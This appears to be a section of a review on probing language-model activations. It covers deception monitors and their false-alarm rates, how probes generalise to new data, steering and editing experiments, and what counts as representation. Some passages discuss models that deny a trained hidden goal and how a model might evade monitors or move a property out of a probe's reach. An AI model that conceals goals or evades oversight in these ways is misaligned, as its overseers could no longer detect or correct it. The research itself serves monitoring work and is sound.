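In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have that goal. A monitor that read only the text could not tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, then out of a million denials the probe would flag 940 lies and 29,970 honest denials, so 97% of its alarms would be false. At that setting, it could select cases for a more intensive check, but it shouldn't trigger a penalty by itself.

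### When a monitor meets new data

A probe's high score often doesn't carry over to new kinds of data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on two new data sets combined was 0.722. In one of these sets, honest and deceptive examples differed only in their system prompts, as in the training data, and a probe reached 0.992. In the other, a role-playing set, the answers themselves differed, and no probe exceeded 0.706. The probes may therefore have learned to detect an instruction to lie. An earlier probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.964 on the role-playing set, and model size may explain the difference, according to the paper.

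*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer. The best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but that choice used the test results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the type of deception is known in advance. The paper recommends matching probes to the threats an organisation faces.

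Google found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which are common in production. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes transfer to other deployed systems. Its labels come from a language model judge, and the evaluation leaves out passages the judge did not label. If those passages are the hard ones, real detection rates will be lower than reported.

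A failure on new data can be misread too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model learns a secret bit from its system prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Let t be the true bit, written as +1 or −1, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The answer the game calls for is

a = t·r.

With allies, a and t are equal, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether we call it a truth probe or an answer probe. With rivals, a and t are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for t and its AUROC for a add up to 1.

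Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies then scored 0.006 for the truth with rivals, but a linear probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 on the same states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. Even so, the result shows that a score below chance is no evidence that the truth is gone.

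Retraining the probe for each condition can also create differences. Across 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 with rivals, while one fixed probe always scored at least 0.875.

Monitors have mostly been used on models that were not trying to evade them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* calls deliberate evasion an open problem, especially if training uses the probe's scores. It would help to know whether the model uses the property that the probe detects. In the running example, training could remove y from the state without affecting the output if reader B is the only reader, but removing y would change the model's answers if reader A is there too. So a property that the model needs is probably harder to hide, although training could still move it into a form that the probe misses.

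### Steering and editing

Someone editing a model can't infer from a probe's accuracy whether changing the property will change the output, as the experiments on truth directions showed. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured both the accuracy and the effect on the output for hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia.

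Their method starts with the model's own computation. It approximates how the state at "Tokyo" affects a later state at "Japan" by a linear map, using the average of the derivatives over many examples. It then inverts the map to find the direction in the earlier state that corresponds to each parent. *Accuracy* is the share of items whose state aligns best with the correct parent's direction. For *causality*, the researchers subtract the direction of the true parent at every layer and add that of another, then count how often the model gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. They tested both on branches of the hierarchy held out of the map's training. Each cell gives accuracy, then causality:

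| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

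For organisms, accuracy in Qwen3 14B was only slightly lower than in Llama 3.2 3B, but edits worked less than a fifth as often. Shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy to below 0.02 in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length almost never changed the answer (0.0014). Both measures therefore depend on the right directions.

Low causality shows that these directions are weak controls, not that Qwen3 14B ignores the hierarchy. The researchers kept only items that the models had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so each model must get the parent from somewhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned on one domain often still decoded parents in another, but edits along them worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never.

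No single way of finding a steering direction is best everywhere, so anyone editing a model has to test the particular edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the inverted map had an average causality of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for a linear classifier and 0.16 for the average state of each parent's children. For truth in LLaMA-2-13B, however, class averages steered much better than a classifier.

A good edit should also change the facts that follow from the edited one. When Sakata and colleagues changed the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model's answers for the city's region and continent also changed, from Western Asia to Northern Africa and from Asia to Africa. Across all location edits in Llama 3.1 8B that should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Since the region and continent changed more often than the country,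 the model can't simply have inferred the continent from the new country. The edit probably carried information about the continent directly.

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the correct consequences of an edit are known exactly. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that linear probes could decode the carries in addition problems from Olmo-3-7B's activations. Dalton then tried to change a carry so that only the intended digit of the answer changed. Steering along the probes' directions failed. Distributed alignment search, which learns what to swap between problems, produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for an early version of the model and 12.5% for the final one. Copying whole states over eight tokens never produced the complete predicted answer.

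Dalton notes that these failures don't prove the model ignores carries, because the interventions may have targeted the wrong place or the wrong form. The model also wrote out its working, and suppressing attention to written steps involving carries changed its later predictions, so some of the information may reach the answer through the text. But the decodable carries have so far been of no use for correcting the model's arithmetic by editing its states.

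### Decodable answers on error trials

When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, this may suggest that the model knows the answer but doesn't use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a simple memory task. In one version, KEY1 is set to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with long stretches of filler after each, and the model has to give the value of KEY1. In another, one key is given three values in turn, and the model has to give the first value.

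Linear probes trained on the last position of Qwen2.5-3B were tested on trials where the model had named a wrong value. With about 50 possible values, chance accuracy is about 2%.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe on errors, middle layer | Probe on errors, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
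| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% score is by far the highest of the four at the final layer. The other three are still well above chance, and they may understate what a probe can find, because each probe had only about 400 training examples for about 50 values.

Karim and colleagues measure "used" information by the mutual information between the correct value and the model's answer. If a probe recovers more than the answer contains, they call the difference present but not used. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that later computation ignores the value. Reader A in the running example is wrong on 15.9% of inputs, and a probe recovers y on all of them. Reader A still uses y on these inputs, and y moves its score towards the correct answer, but n moves the score further in the other direction. Karim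 and colleagues' own explanation, a bias towards recent values, is also compatible with the model using the correct value but another value outweighing it.

The probe may also have computed the answer in a way the model does not. In the two-key task, the filler repeated the wrong value twelve times, and the correct answer was always the value of KEY1. A probe could therefore do well by detecting which value appears only once, even if the state didn't link that value to KEY1. Asking for KEY2 in half of the prompts would make this shortcut fail.

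With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can do the task when the evidence is close by. But the extra text also changes its internal states, so we can't tell from the improvement what happened to the information in the failed trials.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar mismatch in questions about cause and effect. They asked eight models 80 yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. The models gave the answer supported by the evidence in the prompt only 35–52.5% of the time, while linear probes decoded it at least 96.9% of the time. The probes were trained on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, so they could have learned to follow either. Their success on the imaginary-world questions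 shows that they followed the evidence.

Ding and Zhang also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the decodable answer. They compared pairs of questions that swap cause and effect, and removed the direction along which the paired states differed most. This reduced the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had no effect. However, removing the largest difference between two states tends to make their outputs more alike, whatever that difference represents. LEACE, which removes only what a linear probe can use to tell the answers apart, reduced the difference in output probabilities by 22%, so most of the 96% reduction may have little to do with the decodable answer.

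Changing the state along their direction did not reliably change the model's answers either. Copying in the whole state from a commonsense question at layer 27 of a 28-layer model corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but copying the state that close to the output largely copies the other question's answer.

Both studies establish that a wrong output doesn't imply missing information, which matters when judging a model only by its answers. But they don't establish that the right answer was in a form the model's later layers could have used. A more direct test of that would change the decodable answer in the residual stream on trials where the model errs, and measure whether the scores for the candidate answers change, even if the top choice stays the same.

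### Locating a computation

The probe scores in the memory task rise from 8.3% in the middle of the network to 73.9% at the end, so the correct value becomes linearly decodable somewhere in between. Karim and colleagues tried to locate the failure by copying individual sublayer updates from prompts the model answered correctly into prompts it got wrong. Several late attention updates raised the score of the correct value relative to its competitor, and some late MLP updates lowered it. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the correct value and late MLPs corrupt it.

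The MLP result has another possible explanation. Experiments on self-repair found that late MLPs often lower the score of an answer that already scores high. When the model is right, they may lower the score of the right value. Copying this effect into a failing run would lower the score there too, even if the MLPs didn't cause the failure. The experiment also measured the output rather than how decodable the value was, so it doesn't show that an attention layer wrote the value.

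Barez and colleagues similarly argue that, in localisation generally, a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of a mechanism, because models often store and process the same information in several places. Finding a good layer to edit is therefore not the same as finding where the model does the computation.

### What it takes to represent something

Machine-learning papers often call any internal vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for something that helps explain behaviour, and two recent accounts apply this stricter sense to language models.

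Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word's part of speech. For Harding, this happens when later layers, using the activation as they usually do, treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

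In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature, but does not claim that each is necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about the feature, that the system can exploit that information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

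Both accounts require presence and use. Yetman's condition that the system can exploit the information is close to linear decodability, since he takes a small probe's success as evidence that the condition is met. Neither account requires knowing which layer wrote the information.

Harding and Yetman disagree about whether representation is relative to a task. Harding's criteria always refer to a task. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto explains how someone can get between any two points in the city, not just how they make one particular trip. Harding's version is the safer guide for reporting experiments, because every test of use measures a particular output, such as the choice of bracket type in the bracket models.

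Harding and Yetman also disagree about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representations should help explain failures as well as successes. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, and a map that is correct only about highways works for a driver who stays on them.

Harding's criterion suggests another way to describe the error trials. When reader A gets y wrong, the whole state still determines y, but reader A receives only the first coordinate, which has the wrong sign, so the state misrepresents y to reader A. The states in the memory task may likewise misrepresent the answer to the model's output layer, while a probe with different weights reads it correctly. If so, it would be wrong to say that the model represents the right answer but doesn't output it.

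When every attempted probe fails, the failures are better evidence about how the information is encoded than about whether it is present, because the injectivity results make absence very unlikely for anything the prompt determines. Yetman is therefore too optimistic about probing when he treats such failures as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is absent. But his conclusion that Othello-GPT represents its board fits the editing experiments well.

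Claiming that a model knows something may require still more evidence. Yetman leaves open whether any of these representations amount to beliefs or knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a working definition of belief for their lie detector that doesn't refer to internal states. They count a model as believing a statement if its context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model learned data that it could not have predicted well without taking the statement to be true. Such evidence, together with a test of use, would support "the model knows" much better than a probe score does.

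### The case for probes as they are

Probes can be good instruments even though they are limited as explanations. A researcher can choose exactly what a probe should detect, train it quickly and measure its error rate on held-out data. An explanation of a mechanism rarely has such a clear measure of error. Yetman adds that a probe that picks up a correlate of its target has still found real information. For example, neurons early in the visual system respond directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain uses their activity to detect objects.

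A probe used as a monitor can learn a correlate of its label, and an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this. Yetman describes probes that separated true statements from false ones in LLaMA but did much worse on negated statements, with some performing worse than chance. The XOR results showed that combinations of unrelated features can also become linearly decodable. A low alarm rate can't establish that a model is safe, so Barez and colleagues list judging safety or alignment from probing results as an inappropriate use.

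Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, test causal relevance, show trends across layers, distinguish encoding from causation, and repeat the analysis with other random seeds and data splits. These standards suit studies that try to explain a model. A monitor does not need the causal test and may benefit from a complex probe, but it needs harder tests on new data, including long inputs, unfamiliar kinds of deception and realistic rates of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

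### Wording a result

The safest wording specifies the state, the data and the measurement. If a probe fails to decode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, "a linear probe trained on 2,000 sentences did no better than chance" is a defensible report, but "the model does not encode number" is not. Similarly, "this edit did not change the answer" claims less than "the model does not use number". The following table applies this to the same example, with invented figures.

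| Claim | Model wording | Least evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "The state at the last word after layer 12 contains at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural." | The entropy of the labels minus a probe's cross-entropy on held-out data, with an estimate of sampling error. To claim only that the information is present, an argument that the prompt determines the property can be enough |
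| Linearly decodable | "On sentences with new nouns, a linear probe of this state predicts the subject's number with 96% accuracy, against 70% for a probe of the embedding." | A linear probe, a split that keeps words and templates apart, a constant guess and an embedding or untrained baseline, and test data in which likely correlates vary independently |
| Written | "Attention in layer 11 supplies this position with the subject's number. Without its update, a newly trained probe falls from 96% to 55%." | Removing or swapping the update, rerunning the later layers and training a new probe. To say that the layer computes the number, also a check that it did not copy it from another position |
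| Used | "Changing the subject's number in this state switches the model's choice from *is* to *are* in 70% of sentences." | An edit that changes the output in the predicted way, a control edit of equal size, a check that other properties stayed the same and, for a learned direction, a comparison with copying the whole state |
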